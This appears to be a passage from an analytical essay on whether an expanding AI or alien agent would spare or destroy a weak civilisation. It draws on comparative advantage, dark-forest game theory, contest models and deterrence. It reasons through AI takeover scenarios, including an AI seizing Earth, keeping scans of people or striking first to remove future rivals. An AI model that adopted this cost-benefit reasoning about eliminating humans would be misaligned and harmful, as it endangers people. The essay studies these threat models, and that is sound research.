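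People also need enough income to live on. On the earlier figures, growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of light. To buy that light in an open market, a person would have to do work worth more than what an AI could do with the same power. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law keeps wages above subsistence, and that there are far fewer horses now than before the car. Even *AGI will not make labor worthless*, which predicts that people will do well by specialising and trading with AI, accepts that comparative advantage could guarantee work but not enough to eat.

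Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* defends the optimistic view by arguing that computing power will remain scarce, because chips are approaching physical limits and need land, capital and electricity. An AI would then have reason to leave some tasks to people. But scarcity would also give an AI more reason to want the energy and land that people use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* adds that people will probably use valuable inputs less efficiently than AI, and that dealing with people takes time and effort.

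The strong may still trade with the weak. People are often said not to trade with ants, and Grace (2023) thinks it is broadly wrong to explain this by human power alone. If people could do something useful that machines could not, or if robbing them took a lot of resources, an AI might well prefer a deal. Soares replies that a capable enough AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. If so, the deal would last only until the AI learned how to do this.

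### A civilisation as a source of information

An AI might also spare humanity in order to learn from it. Carl Shulman, another researcher who took part in the discussion under Soares's essay, lists science among the practical reasons an indifferent AI might have for sparing people. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations would have only one living example to study, and humanity would be just as useful for this despite having little matter and energy.

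But an AI could keep much of the information without keeping the people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell the recordings to aliens. A recording doesn't need farmland or a gap in the swarm, and maintaining it wouldn't delay expansion.

A recording of people leaves out everything they would have done next. An AI unsure what it might later want to know could have good reason to wait, because it cannot undo an extinction. Suppose it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that living people will turn out to be worth a million times the resources needed to keep them. The expected benefit is then 1,000 times those resources, and the AI should keep them alive. But if it trusted its scans enough to restart everyone from them, it could preserve the same option with far fewer resources. The AI therefore has the most reason to keep people alive for information while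 it cannot yet copy them accurately, which is also when it is most likely to see them as a threat.

### Kindness in the hope of kindness

Even an AI with no equal on Earth might one day meet something stronger. There are several arguments that it should spare the weak because doing so would lead others to treat it better. Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of his optimism about slight motives to trade of this general kind, and 40 per cent to the chance that an AI would care for reasons of its own.

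In the simplest version, the AI later meets aliens who want to know whether they can trust it. How it treated its makers would be useful evidence, and treating them well might take less than a billionth of its resources. The aliens might also reward it directly for having kept humanity alive. An AI that was sure it would never meet an equal would not have these reasons to spare humanity, but it might need a very long time to become sure.

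Christiano describes a version in which the two sides need not meet. A civilisation that kept control of its AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people in case it was.

He also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents decide elsewhere. If an AI spares a weaker civilisation, it has some reason to think that other agents who reason as it does will also make concessions to values they don't share, including its own. Soares says ECL has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

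All three versions have the same arithmetic. If p is the chance that sparing people brings a reward and b is the size of that reward as a share of the AI's resources, the AI should spare them when:

pb > s

Suppose s is Earth's share of sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the reward is a thousandth of the AI's resources. A 1 in 2 million chance of receiving the reward would then be enough to make sparing Earth worthwhile. People disagree about whether an argument that relies on such small numbers is persuasive.

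However, some other agent might reward the AI for doing something else with Earth, which is an equally remote possibility, so p has to be the chance of a reward for sparing people minus the chance of an equal reward for doing the opposite. An agent with enough resources to offer a reward would also have countless other uses for them. Greenblatt answers that it would be surprising if the agent offering the most wanted something as bad for people as death.

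A buyer might not insist on people living freely on Earth, though. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one participant argued that stored copies of people would appeal to the widest range of buyers, including those who just found humans interesting. An AI could then store copies of everyone, take the planet and wait for offers. Someone replying to a similar point accepted that people should count as dead if their copies are never run, but argued that running the copies would take so few resources that almost any motive for doing it would be enough.

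## The case that civilisations are destroyed for safety, whatever they are worth

An agent that wants nothing from a planet might still destroy its inhabitants because of what they could do later. S, the safety an agent gains by removing a target, depends on the target's future, and a civilisation that is poor now may later become powerful. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would double every 35 years and match the Sun's total output in about 1,500 years.

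Distance makes this growth more worrying. An agent 100 light years away sees humanity as it was a century ago, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 1,000 years to arrive. At the same rate of growth, humanity would by then be using nearly three billion times as much energy as it was when the light the agent saw left Earth. An agent that waited until its neighbour looked dangerous could be centuries too late.

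### The dark forest

The best-known argument for striking early comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*. Liu compares each civilisation to a hunter who creeps through a forest at night and shoots anyone he finds. According to the dark forest argument, a civilisation should hide from any other it detects or destroy it at once.

One premise is that civilisations cannot verify each other's intentions. They share no language or history, and exchanging a question and answer may take centuries. Each side must also wonder what the other suspects, which is the novel's "chain of suspicion". Another premise is that technology can advance suddenly, so a weak civilisation may overtake a strong one before the strong one learns of it.

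Naudé turns these premises into two small games between Earth and an advanced alien civilisation, which he expects to be an AI. In one game, Earth decides whether to broadcast its existence. If it does, the AI can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth −1 and gives the AI a positive score, here called g, for removing a possible future enemy. Every other outcome, including Earth staying silent, gives both sides 0. The AI would therefore strike if Earth broadcast, and Earth, foreseeing this, does best to stay silent.

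The other game begins once the AI has found Earth.

| The AI's choice | Earth's choice | AI's score | Earth's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | None | g | −1 |
| Does nothing | Strikes | −1 | g |
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the AI does nothing, Earth can choose between g and 0, so it strikes. The AI foresees this and strikes first. Naudé concludes that striking is the AI's dominant strategy.

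That conclusion follows almost entirely from the scores. The AI gets g by striking and can never get more than 0 by holding back, so it would strike even if Earth had no weapons and could never get any. But g stands for the value of preventing an attack from Earth, so it should be zero when Earth could never attack. Neither game subtracts anything for striking, although Naudé warns that a strike might reveal the attacker's location.

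### Putting a price on the strike

Let k be everything the agent loses by striking, including the weapon and the risk that somebody sees it. Let p be the probability that the target, if the agent leaves it alone, later inflicts a loss L. The agent should strike only if:

pL > k

In the rule for expanding agents, pL is S. The condition assumes that K, the value of the target intact, is zero and that the strike always works. A strike that fails half the time removes only half the danger and gives the survivors a reason to attack that they may not have had before.

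Suppose an agent would lose 1,000,000 units if it were successfully attacked, and it knows of two inhabited planets. One is poor but growing fast. The agent sees a 1 in 10 chance that the planet's people will ever be strong enough to attack, a 1 in 10 chance that they would then want to, and a 1 in 10 chance that they would succeed. So p, the chance of a successful attack, is 1 in 1,000. The other planet is ten times richer, but its technology has not changed for 100,000 years. The agent puts the chance that its people will ever be strong enough at 1 in 10,000. If the other two chances are the same, p is 1 in a million.

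| Cost of a strike (k) | Poor, fast-growing planet (pL = 1,000) | Richer, stagnant planet (pL = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Spares it | Spares it |
| 100 | Destroys it | Spares it |
| 0.5 | Destroys it | Destroys it |

When a strike costs 100, the agent destroys the poorer planet and spares the richer one. Stagnation protects a target better than poverty does, but as the strike cost k approaches zero, the agent destroys everyone it cannot completely rule out as a threat, as the AI does in Naudé's games.

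The energy needed for a strike might well be negligible for an advanced agent. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released something like 10²⁴ joules, and Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm would collect that much in under a hundredth of a second. Naudé mentions a weapon that needs even less energy, a broadcast containing malicious code that a young civilisation downloads and runs. For an agent with a swarm, most of k would have to come from something other than energy, such as the danger of exposure.

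The decision also depends on when the attack would come and how heavily the agent discounts the future. Suppose the growing planet would attack in 1,000 years. An agent that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year would value pL at about 0.05 today and spare the planet. At 0.1 per cent, it would value pL at about 370 and destroy the planet if k were 100. So an agent patient enough to wait centuries for a return also has more reason to fear a neighbour that is still weak.

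If L has no upper limit, pL can exceed whatever the agent would lose by attacking, however unlikely the threat. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises to come back with a fortune. If the promised fortune is large enough, the expected gain is more than the wallet holds, even though the mugger is almost certainly lying. Naudé says that a sound calculation must either limit how much any outcome can count or ignore very small probabilities. An agent that did neither might destroy the stagnant planet over a one-in-a-trillion threat. But it would also have to consider the equally remote chance that something far stronger would punish it for doing so.

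Unlike an agent 100 light years away, the fleet in the opening example can watch the planet and respond within days, so it loses little by waiting until the inhabitants start to leave. It could also destroy their rockets and leave their cities alone, much like the guards in the aestivation hypothesis. Fear therefore gives a distant agent more reason to strike early than it gives one that has already arrived. The fleet might still prefer to destroy the inhabitants if it had to guard them for millions of years and one lapse could be disastrous.

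### Two sides that fear each other

In the examples so far, p is fixed, but a target might attack only because it expects the agent to attack. Two sides are in a Hobbesian trap when both would prefer peace but attack out of fear of each other.

Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied this idea to alien contact in 2018. They begin with a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is "risk-dominant", meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is as likely to attack as to hold back. They argue that humanity would be in the same position with aliens it could not talk to, but say it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity should strike first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reviews their work along with other models of whether to strike first.

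Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, works out how much fear would justify an attack. Suppose two equally strong civilisations have found each other. Extinction would be a loss of M, a strike succeeds with probability q, and the other side strikes with probability r. A civilisation that waits has an expected loss of rqM. If it attacks and fails, the other side strikes back, so its expected loss is (1 − q)qM plus the cost of the strike, k. Attacking is better when:

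r > 1 − q + k/(qM)

If strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time and use very few resources, a civilisation should attack once it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the other side will. If they succeed only 30 per cent of the time, that chance must exceed 70 per cent. Treating extinction as a greater loss doesn't lower these thresholds further, because a failed attack also risks extinction.

The formula also shows when the chain of suspicion escalates. In the usual account, even a small fear grows until attack seems certain. A 10 per cent fear that the other side is hostile becomes 19 per cent once each side allows for the other's fear, then 27 per cent, and eventually approaches 100 per cent. Ou made this argument in an earlier version of the essay and corrected it in September 2026. Fear escalates this way only if some peaceful civilisations would attack at almost any level of fear.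 If all of them would attack only above 30 per cent, the fear stays at 10 per cent, because no peaceful civilisation has a reason to attack and the others can work that out.

But a poor target is often weaker than the attacker. If it cannot strike back, a failed attack does not expose the attacker to the retaliation that makes equals hesitate. The attacker then compares rqM with k alone, which is the condition pL > k again.

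Ou's simulation shows the same pattern. Civilisations appear at random, grow, sometimes leap ahead in technology, and learn from the attacks they see. They use a version of the formula, adjusted for unequal strength, to decide whether to attack. The table shows how often non-hostile civilisations attacked the others they found.

| Civilisation found | Share attacked |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
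| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About the same size | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

These civilisations attacked a median of 36 per cent of those they found, and 37 per cent when Ou removed hostile civilisations from the simulation. Without sudden leaps in technology, the median was 18 per cent. The cost of a strike made the biggest difference. When Ou raised it from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, the median fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent.

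In another simulation, civilisations inherited their strategies instead of reasoning about them. Under its standard settings, strikes almost disappeared. Most victims had not noticed their attackers, so killing them brought little safety, while failed or visible strikes put the attackers in danger. Ou says the simulations illustrate the argument and are not evidence about the universe. But together they suggest that small civilisations have most to fear from strong neighbours that reason about the future and can strike at little loss to themselves.

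The case for hiding needs much weaker assumptions than the case for striking. In Ou's model, a civilisation has reason to hide if some others are hostile and broadcasting makes it easier to find. Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* similarly distinguishes having reason to fear a murderous civilisation from having reason to become one. The novel assumes that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed, but Ou's formal model does not include this assumption. Competition for resources might make civilisations more hostile, but the case for striking does not require it.

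*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilisations that try to predict one another's decisions. Kuusela and Roy treat the drawbacks of attacking as mostly moral, because they expect the weapon itself to require few resources. In the rule for expanding agents, such drawbacks are part of K. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked a growing neighbour when they were unsure what it would want later.

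Their model favours the attacker by assuming that attacks arrive immediately, never fail against a weaker target and leave no survivors to take revenge. If attacks took time to arrive, the attacker would have to guess how strong the target would be by then, which could make it strike sooner or deter it from striking at all.

### Neighbours that nobody has seen

Jebari and Andrea Asker argued in 2024 that undetected civilisations could prevent a Hobbesian trap. In Dam's summary, they reason that if humanity found one civilisation nearby, it would probably have missed many more. Since humanity would have survived among all of them, something must be stopping them from attacking, and humanity would not need to strike first. Jebari and Asker leave open what that is.

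Suppose an agent has lived among 100 unseen neighbours for 10,000 years. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking it in any century, its chance of surviving so long would be about 1 in 22,000. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, its chance of surviving would be about 37 per cent. Its survival is therefore good evidence that its neighbours rarely attack. The argument is weaker for humanity, which has used radio for little more than a century, because its neighbours may not have noticed it yet.

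Unseen neighbours could also be additional attackers. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, study a series of games drawn from Liu's novels. Dam describes one in which many civilisations would each gain v if somebody destroyed a newly found planet, but whoever did it would have to pay c. The attack is anonymous, and everyone would prefer someone else to carry it out. In equilibrium, each civilisation holds back just often enough to keep the others willing to take either course. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches:

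1 − c/v

If c is a tenth of v and there are two civilisations, each attacks with a probability of 90 per cent, and the planet has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. With 100 civilisations, the probability that each attacks falls to about 2 per cent, but the planet's chance of surviving rises only to about 10 per cent. Navarro and Pereau say that "a world-killer will always emerge", but under their formula the planet has some chance of surviving whenever c is above zero. If c is greater than v, no civilisation has a reason to attack.

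The game also depends on the attack being anonymous. Korhonen's point about witnesses who strike back counts against that. Chao Yu made a similar point in 2015, again in Dam's summary, warning that a hunter who shoots a child may attract better hunters. If attackers risk being seen, c is higher, and could be far higher than the weapon alone would make it.

Kwan Hong Tan studied both situations in two preprints in September 2026. Tan's model of two civilisations deliberately leaves out third parties. In it, a civilisation attacks once a quantity μ reaches the ratio C/D, a condition with the same form as p > k/L. In Tan's larger simulation, civilisations appear and disappear, and observers become more hostile when they see an attack. Dam reports that Tan found the dark forest occurs only under certain conditions.

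### When the list of neighbours is incomplete

Dam asks how much confidence any argument for striking deserves when unseen civilisations might respond. Ten of the sixteen treatments Dam examined assume a known set of players, but in Dam's model the agent can never be sure it has found everyone, which Dam calls an open roster. A civilisation it has missed could attack the agent, protect it or destroy the neighbour it has found, and might do so because of what the agent chose.

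The agent wants to survive for as long as possible. It can strike the neighbour it has found, collaborate with it or do neither. There is a first step, in which nobody attacks the agent, followed by n later steps. The agent has a probability a of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it.

The best case for striking is a neighbour that the agent knows will attack in every later step. Dam sets a at 90 per cent, gives each of the neighbour's attacks a 99 per cent chance of destroying the agent, and gives each of the agent's strikes a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour. With two later steps and nobody else involved, the agent's chances of still being there are:

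| Start of | If it does nothing | If it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 | 1 |
| Second step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third step | 0.008 | 0.73 |
| Expected steps | 1.91 | 2.63 |

Striking gives the agent 0.722 more steps, a gain that Dam calls m. But suppose powerful unseen guardians destroy the aggressor immediately, whatever the agent does, and then protect the agent almost perfectly if it held back but almost certainly destroy it if it struck. The agent would then gain nearly a(n − 1) steps by holding back, which is 0.9 when there are two later steps.

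If the agent gives this possibility a probability w, striking is the better choice as long as (1 − w)m is greater than wa(n − 1). Rearranging gives a threshold for w:

m / (m + a(n − 1))

Dam proves that no other behaviour by unseen civilisations could be a stronger reason against the strike. If the agent thinks the chance that any of them will act is below the threshold, it should strike, whatever else it believes about them. Above the threshold, some beliefs about them would be reasons to hold back.

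| Later steps | Gain from striking (m) | Most that the guardians can offset | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179 | 0.039 |

The gain from striking stops growing much when the agent plans far ahead, because it still has a 10 per cent chance of dying in every step. Guardians could almost remove this danger, so their protection is worth more the further ahead the agent plans. An agent that plans for 200 steps can therefore be sure that striking is best only if it puts the chance of unseen civilisations becoming involved below about 4 per cent, even though the neighbour in this example is certain to attack.

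Most of that fall in the threshold depends on the guardians' generosity. If unseen civilisations might attack but never help, the threshold stays at about 0.47 for all three periods. Distance also matters. With six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen civilisation is close enough for its response to arrive before the fifth.

An agent above the threshold may still have good reason to strike, for example if it thinks unseen civilisations pay no attention to its behaviour. The same test applies to restraint and collaboration, since guardians could punish those too. When a response could arrive in the next step and Dam assumes nothing else about unseen civilisations, the threshold is below one half for every course of action, so Dam recommends none of them.

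The case for striking a poor target is much weaker than the case for striking a known aggressor. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its neighbour is this aggressor and a 99 per cent chance that it is harmless. Over two later steps, the gain from striking falls from 0.722 to about 0.007 steps, and the threshold falls to about 0.8 per cent. So the agent could ignore what anyone unseen might do only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that none of them would act.

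For this question, the most important thing Dam omits is what the agent would lose by striking. In the model, the agent loses nothing by attacking unless the attack would itself destroy the agent. If the neighbour is harmless and nobody else acts, the agent survives equally long whether it strikes or not. A loss equivalent to just a hundredth of a step would make sparing that neighbour the better choice. It would also outweigh the 0.007-step gain from striking the neighbour that is probably harmless, but it would hardly affect the decision to strike the known aggressor.

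The model also keeps each side's chances of success fixed, so it leaves out the main reason to fear a weak neighbour, which is that it could become more dangerous as its technology improves. Adding this growth would strengthen the case for an early strike and adding a cost of striking would weaken it, so the result would again depend on whether pL exceeds k.

### An attacker with one attack

Dam also shows that attacking a harmless neighbour can protect the agent from someone else. Suppose the agent has two unseen enemies, and each can attack only once. The strong enemy already knows where the agent is and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The weak enemy succeeds 10 per cent of the time and will find the agent only if the agent reveals itself by striking the neighbour.

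The strong enemy wants to destroy as much as possible. It has a 90 per cent chance of finding the agent still there, so attacking the agent is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. Attacking elsewhere is worth 0.847, so the strong enemy attacks the agent. But if the agent has struck its neighbour, the weak enemy attacks the agent first. That attack will probably fail, but it might leave the strong enemy with nothing to destroy. This lowers the value of attacking the agent to 0.803, so the strong enemy attacks elsewhere.

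Dam calls this displacement. On average, the agent still exists at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing, even though the neighbour was no threat and neither enemy had anything to fear from the agent. The result depends on a narrow range of values, since the strong enemy changes its mind only if an attack elsewhere is worth between 0.803 and 0.891. The result shows that displacement is possible, but gives no reason to think it is common.

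The strong enemy's decision suggests that poverty could still help a civilisation if the attacker has only one weapon, because the attacker will use it where it expects to gain the most. If it wants to destroy as much power as possible, a poor civilisation is an unattractive target, like poor prey in the foraging models. If it fears future rivals instead, it will compare what its possible targets might become, and could attack a poor but fast-growing civilisation first. An agent that can build as many weapons as it needs doesn't have to choose between targets, so it could attack every one for which pL exceeds k.

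## Whether a target can make itself too costly to take

The resources an agent needs to take a planet depend partly on how the inhabitants respond. They might fight, threaten revenge, destroy what the agent wants, hide or leave. People who think poor targets are safe often assume that at least one of these responses would work, while those who expect automated expansion to take everything assume that none would. Economists have a standard model for the simplest case, in which the inhabitants fight.

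### What a fight is worth to the attacker

The economist Gordon Tullock developed the model to study groups that compete for government favours. Each side puts effort into a contest, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the agent puts in x and the target puts in y, the agent wins with probability x/(x + y). If the planet is worth R to the agent and each unit of effort costs it c, its expected gain is:

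Rx/(x + y) − cx

The agent should add effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly c, which happens when Ry/(x + y)² = c. The target faces the same problem with its own stake and its own cost. Let a be the agent's stake divided by its unit cost of effort, and let d be the same ratio for the target. The two conditions together give x/y = a/d, so the agent's chance of winning is:

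p = a/(a + d)

At that point the agent spends Rp(1 − p) on the fight. Subtracting this from its expected winnings, Rp, leaves Rp². Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives an equivalent formula for two sides with equal costs. If the journey has a fixed cost, F, an attack pays only when:

Rp² > F

The table shows four cases in which F is 20.

| R | Relative strength | Agent's chance of winning (p) | Rp² | Does the attack pay? |
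|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Equal (a = d) | 50% | 25 | Yes |
| 100 | Target twice as strong (d = 2a) | 33% | 11 | No |
| 100 | Agent's effort 100 times cheaper (a = 100d) | 99% | 98 | Yes |
| 10 | Any | Up to 100% | At most 10 | No |

In the rule for expanding agents, C = F + R(1 − p²). C is 95 in the first row and 22 in the third, where the journey accounts for 20. So against a far stronger agent, the planet's defenders add almost nothing to C. The planet in the last row is safe only because the journey would use up more than the planet is worth.

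This may underestimate people who are fighting for their lives. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a contestant's strength from its motivation and shows that one side's strength can offset the other's motivation. In the third row, the inhabitants could make the attack unprofitable if they valued their planet about 124 times as highly as the agent does. They might well value it that highly, but they would have to spend about 3,060 on defence, and Tullock's model doesn't take into account whether they have that much. If they had only 100 to spend, the agent would still win 90 per cent of the time and gain 81.

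The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The exception is a highly decisive conflict, in which a small advantage in effort brings a large advantage in results. But a very poor contender can commit a larger share and still have very little to fight with. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the redistribution of income, the poor can win some of what the rich have, whereas the planet's inhabitants would be fighting only to keep what they already own.

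A poor civilisation might do better to surrender. Tullock's formula rules this out, because a side that makes no effort loses everything. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) proposed that success depends instead on the difference between the two efforts, not their ratio. The loser then keeps something, because it has refuges, the winner has poor information, and finding and extracting the spoils takes work even when nobody resists. In one example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first makes an effort of about 66, and the second does best to make none and keep about 7 per cent. But refuges would offer less protection from machines that planned to dismantle the whole planet and had centuries to search it.

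The inhabitants could also offer the agent a share of what they have. In the third row the agent expects to gain 78 after subtracting what the journey uses up, so it should accept an offer of 79. Nothing in the model would stop it from returning later to take the remaining 21.

F protects a poor target only if the agent has not yet incurred it. A fleet that came for the asteroids has already made the journey, so F is close to zero. If both sides still value the planet equally, the hundredfold advantage would give the fleet 9.8 from the planet worth 10, and it would attack. The inhabitants would then need a way to raise C other than fighting for the planet.

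### The threat of retaliation

Retaliation could do more damage to what the agent owns elsewhere than the planet is worth. Korhonen bases his case for deterrence by retaliation on the early Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower that America deliberately provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten it. The proposal failed partly because some Soviet bombs would almost certainly have got through.

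An interstellar attacker would escape punishment only if it found all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroyed the victims' ability to strike back, and provoked nobody else. If it were 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

At 90 per cent, the chance would be 0.34. Korhonen doubts that an attacker could be even this confident. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, they would be about 200 light years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived. A few survivors could also rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing at 1 per cent a year, could become 7 billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, but that is still short for an attacker hoping to remove a rival for good.

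The survivors' weapon could be as simple as a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light, which carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the world's nuclear arsenal. Korhonen draws on studies of nuclear deterrence from 2009 and 2010 to suggest that a civilisation might be deterred by the prospect of losing 1 to 10 per cent of everything it has. One such probe could do that much damage to a civilisation with a single planet, but not to one with a million star systems.

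However, the threat only needs to outweigh what the agent would gain, which is very little for a poor target. If the planet is worth a thousandth of a developed star system, a 1 in 500 chance of losing one such system outweighs the gain from attacking. But the threat would be difficult to carry out. A fast probe could devastate a planet, but if it flew through a Dyson swarm, it would destroy only the collectors in its path.

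A weapon that can strike back can usually strike first too, so it may raise S as well as C. Let L be what the agent would lose if the target used the weapon successfully. Let u be the chance of this if the agent attacks, and v the chance if it does not. If the agent has no other reason to hold back, the weapon protects the target only when:

(u − v)L > R

Here uL is part of C, and vL is S. If u is 0.185, as Korhonen has it, v is 0.05 and L is 1,000, the left side is 135, so the weapon protects a planet worth 100. If the agent estimates v at 0.2 instead, the left side is negative and the weapon makes an attack more attractive. A more powerful weapon would make it more attractive still. The inhabitants therefore need weapons that would survive an attack and a way to convince the agent that they would never use them first. Korhonen thinks such assurances may be impossible over interstellar distances,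 and he warns that the ability to travel between stars could itself look like a threat.

The victims also need to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that receives only an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear from attacking. If the survivors on a ruined planet suspected ten neighbours equally and struck back at one chosen at random, the real attacker would face only a one-in-ten chance of retaliation.

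Deterrence may fail even when each side knows exactly who the other is. *Deterrence in contests* (2013) shows that, for a broad class of contests, there is no stable outcome in which each side reliably deters the other. It also finds that deterrence can work only if fighting destroys some of what is at stake. War between planets would probably meet that condition, but an agent that wants a planet for its rock may not mind if fighting breaks the rock up.

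Others might punish the agent on the victims' behalf. Korhonen points out that if civilisations are far apart, a young one has time to arm before an attack arrives, and if they are close together, the attack has more witnesses. The most likely witnesses may be colonies of the victim's or the attacker's own species, which could serve as the unseen guardians in Dam's model.

Bose (2016), in *Contributing to public defense in a contest model*, adds to Tullock's contest a common defender that both sides can contribute resources to and that helps whichever side is attacked. If their resources are not too unequal, they contribute and neither attacks. An expanding agent and a single planet would be very unequal, so protection would have to come from someone closer to the agent in strength.

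Korhonen accepts that a civilisation nobody can harm would not fear retaliation. It would also have no reason to attack a harmless species out of fear, but it might still take that species' planet if doing so required almost no effort.

### Destroying what the agent wants

The inhabitants might make their planet less attractive by destroying some of its wealth. Leeson (2014) argues that the Konds of Orissa, in India, used human sacrifice this way. A community with a good harvest was worth raiding, so it spent part of its wealth on sacrificial victims, in a public ceremony that would have been hard to fake. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes Leeson's condition that this makes sense only if conflict is costly enough, and repeats his more familiar example of people in high-crime areas who choose to drive battered cars.

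Tullock's model shows how much the inhabitants would have to destroy. Suppose both sides value what remains equally and F is 20. Against an equally strong agent, a planet worth 100 becomes safe once its value falls just below 80. Against an agent with a hundredfold advantage, its value must fall to about 20. The inhabitants would lose about 80, but if they fought, they could expect to keep only about 0.01. If F were 0.2, they would have to destroy 99.8 per cent of what they had to be safe from the stronger agent.

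Farmers can burn their grain to keep it from raiders, but a planet's inhabitants cannot destroy its rock or use up its star. They could wreck their refined metal, machines and archives, which would matter mainly to an agent that wanted knowledge or wanted materials quickly. If the agent was sparing them for their knowledge, destroying the archives would also remove its reason to spare them.

The inhabitants could instead threaten to destroy everything if the agent attacked. If the threat worked, they would lose nothing. In the third row of the table, it would work only if the agent thought they were about 78 per cent likely to carry it out. That is believable if they expect to die anyway, or if they have built a system that acts without them. It is much less believable if they could surrender and keep 7 per cent, as in Hirshleifer's example, because carrying out the threat would lose them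 that share.

Unlike building weapons, destroying wealth in advance can lower R without raising S. It may even lower S, since a poorer civilisation will probably take longer to become dangerous. A system that could ruin a planet on command might instead raise S, because the agent could worry that it might be used on other targets.

Even a successful sacrifice might not protect the planet for ever. If every civilisation in a region made itself poorer, the agent would have fewer rich targets and would start accepting poorer ones, as the predator does in the foraging models.

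### Hiding

Hiding makes an agent use more resources on searching. If inspecting a system takes 0.01 units of resources and one system in 10,000 has hidden inhabitants, finding each group takes 100 units on average, which is as much as the planet in the first three rows is worth. An agent looking only for inhabited planets would give up, much as states have sometimes given up on peoples who made themselves hard to tax. But an expanding agent inspects systems anyway because it wants their stars and asteroids.

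Hiding people is also easier than hiding the planet they live on. The inhabitants could stop using radio and move underground, but an agent that wants the planet's rock could take it without knowing that anyone lives there. If the agent would spare them for K, they would do better to make themselves known, since it cannot value a civilisation it hasn't noticed.

A target might do better to hide how strong or weak it is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that nothing there can threaten his war galleon. An agent that picks up primitive radio signals could likewise underestimate the civilisation that sent them. The signals could even be bait from an advanced civilisation trying to find its aggressive neighbours and destroy them first.

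Traps that others have disguised as weak civilisations could protect a civilisation that really is weak. In the third row of the table, the agent expects to gain 78 after subtracting the resources used on the journey. If springing a trap would lose it 1,000,000, a chance of about 1 in 13,000 that the planet was a trap would be enough to deter it. If it could lose only the 20 it had used on the journey, the chance would have to be about 80 per cent. Traps would therefore do little to deter an agent that sent expendable machines whose home nobody could trace.

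Uncertainty about a target's strength can also raise S. An agent that cannot tell weak civilisations from strong ones has some reason to fear both, and it may be more suspicious of any it catches hiding.

### Leaving

A small group might escape even if the planet could not. Suppose its ship has a mass of 10,000 tonnes and travels at 1 per cent of light speed. An agent could get the same mass from an asteroid about 20 metres across. Stopping the ship would take about 20,000 times as much energy per kilogram as stopping an asteroid that moves at 20 kilometres a second, so no agent would chase the ship for its materials.

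An agent that wanted to destroy the ship would need far less. A 10-kilogram interceptor hitting the ship at a relative speed of 1 per cent of light speed would carry the energy of about 11,000 tonnes of TNT. The agent could have good reason to send one, because the people on board know what it does to planets and could found a new civilisation that wanted revenge. Leaving therefore brings R close to zero but may raise S.

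They also need somewhere to go. If the agent's frontier is 100 light years away and advances at 5 per cent of light speed, it will overtake the ship after 2,500 years, only 25 light years from home. Any colony the group had founded by then would be another poor target. To stay ahead for good, the ship must travel at least as fast as the frontier.

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider civilisations that live on ships moving at almost the speed of light. At the highest speeds they discuss, 10,000 years pass in the Galaxy for every year on board. They ask how people could cross the Galaxy within a lifetime, but their figures also show how hard it would be for a target to escape this way.

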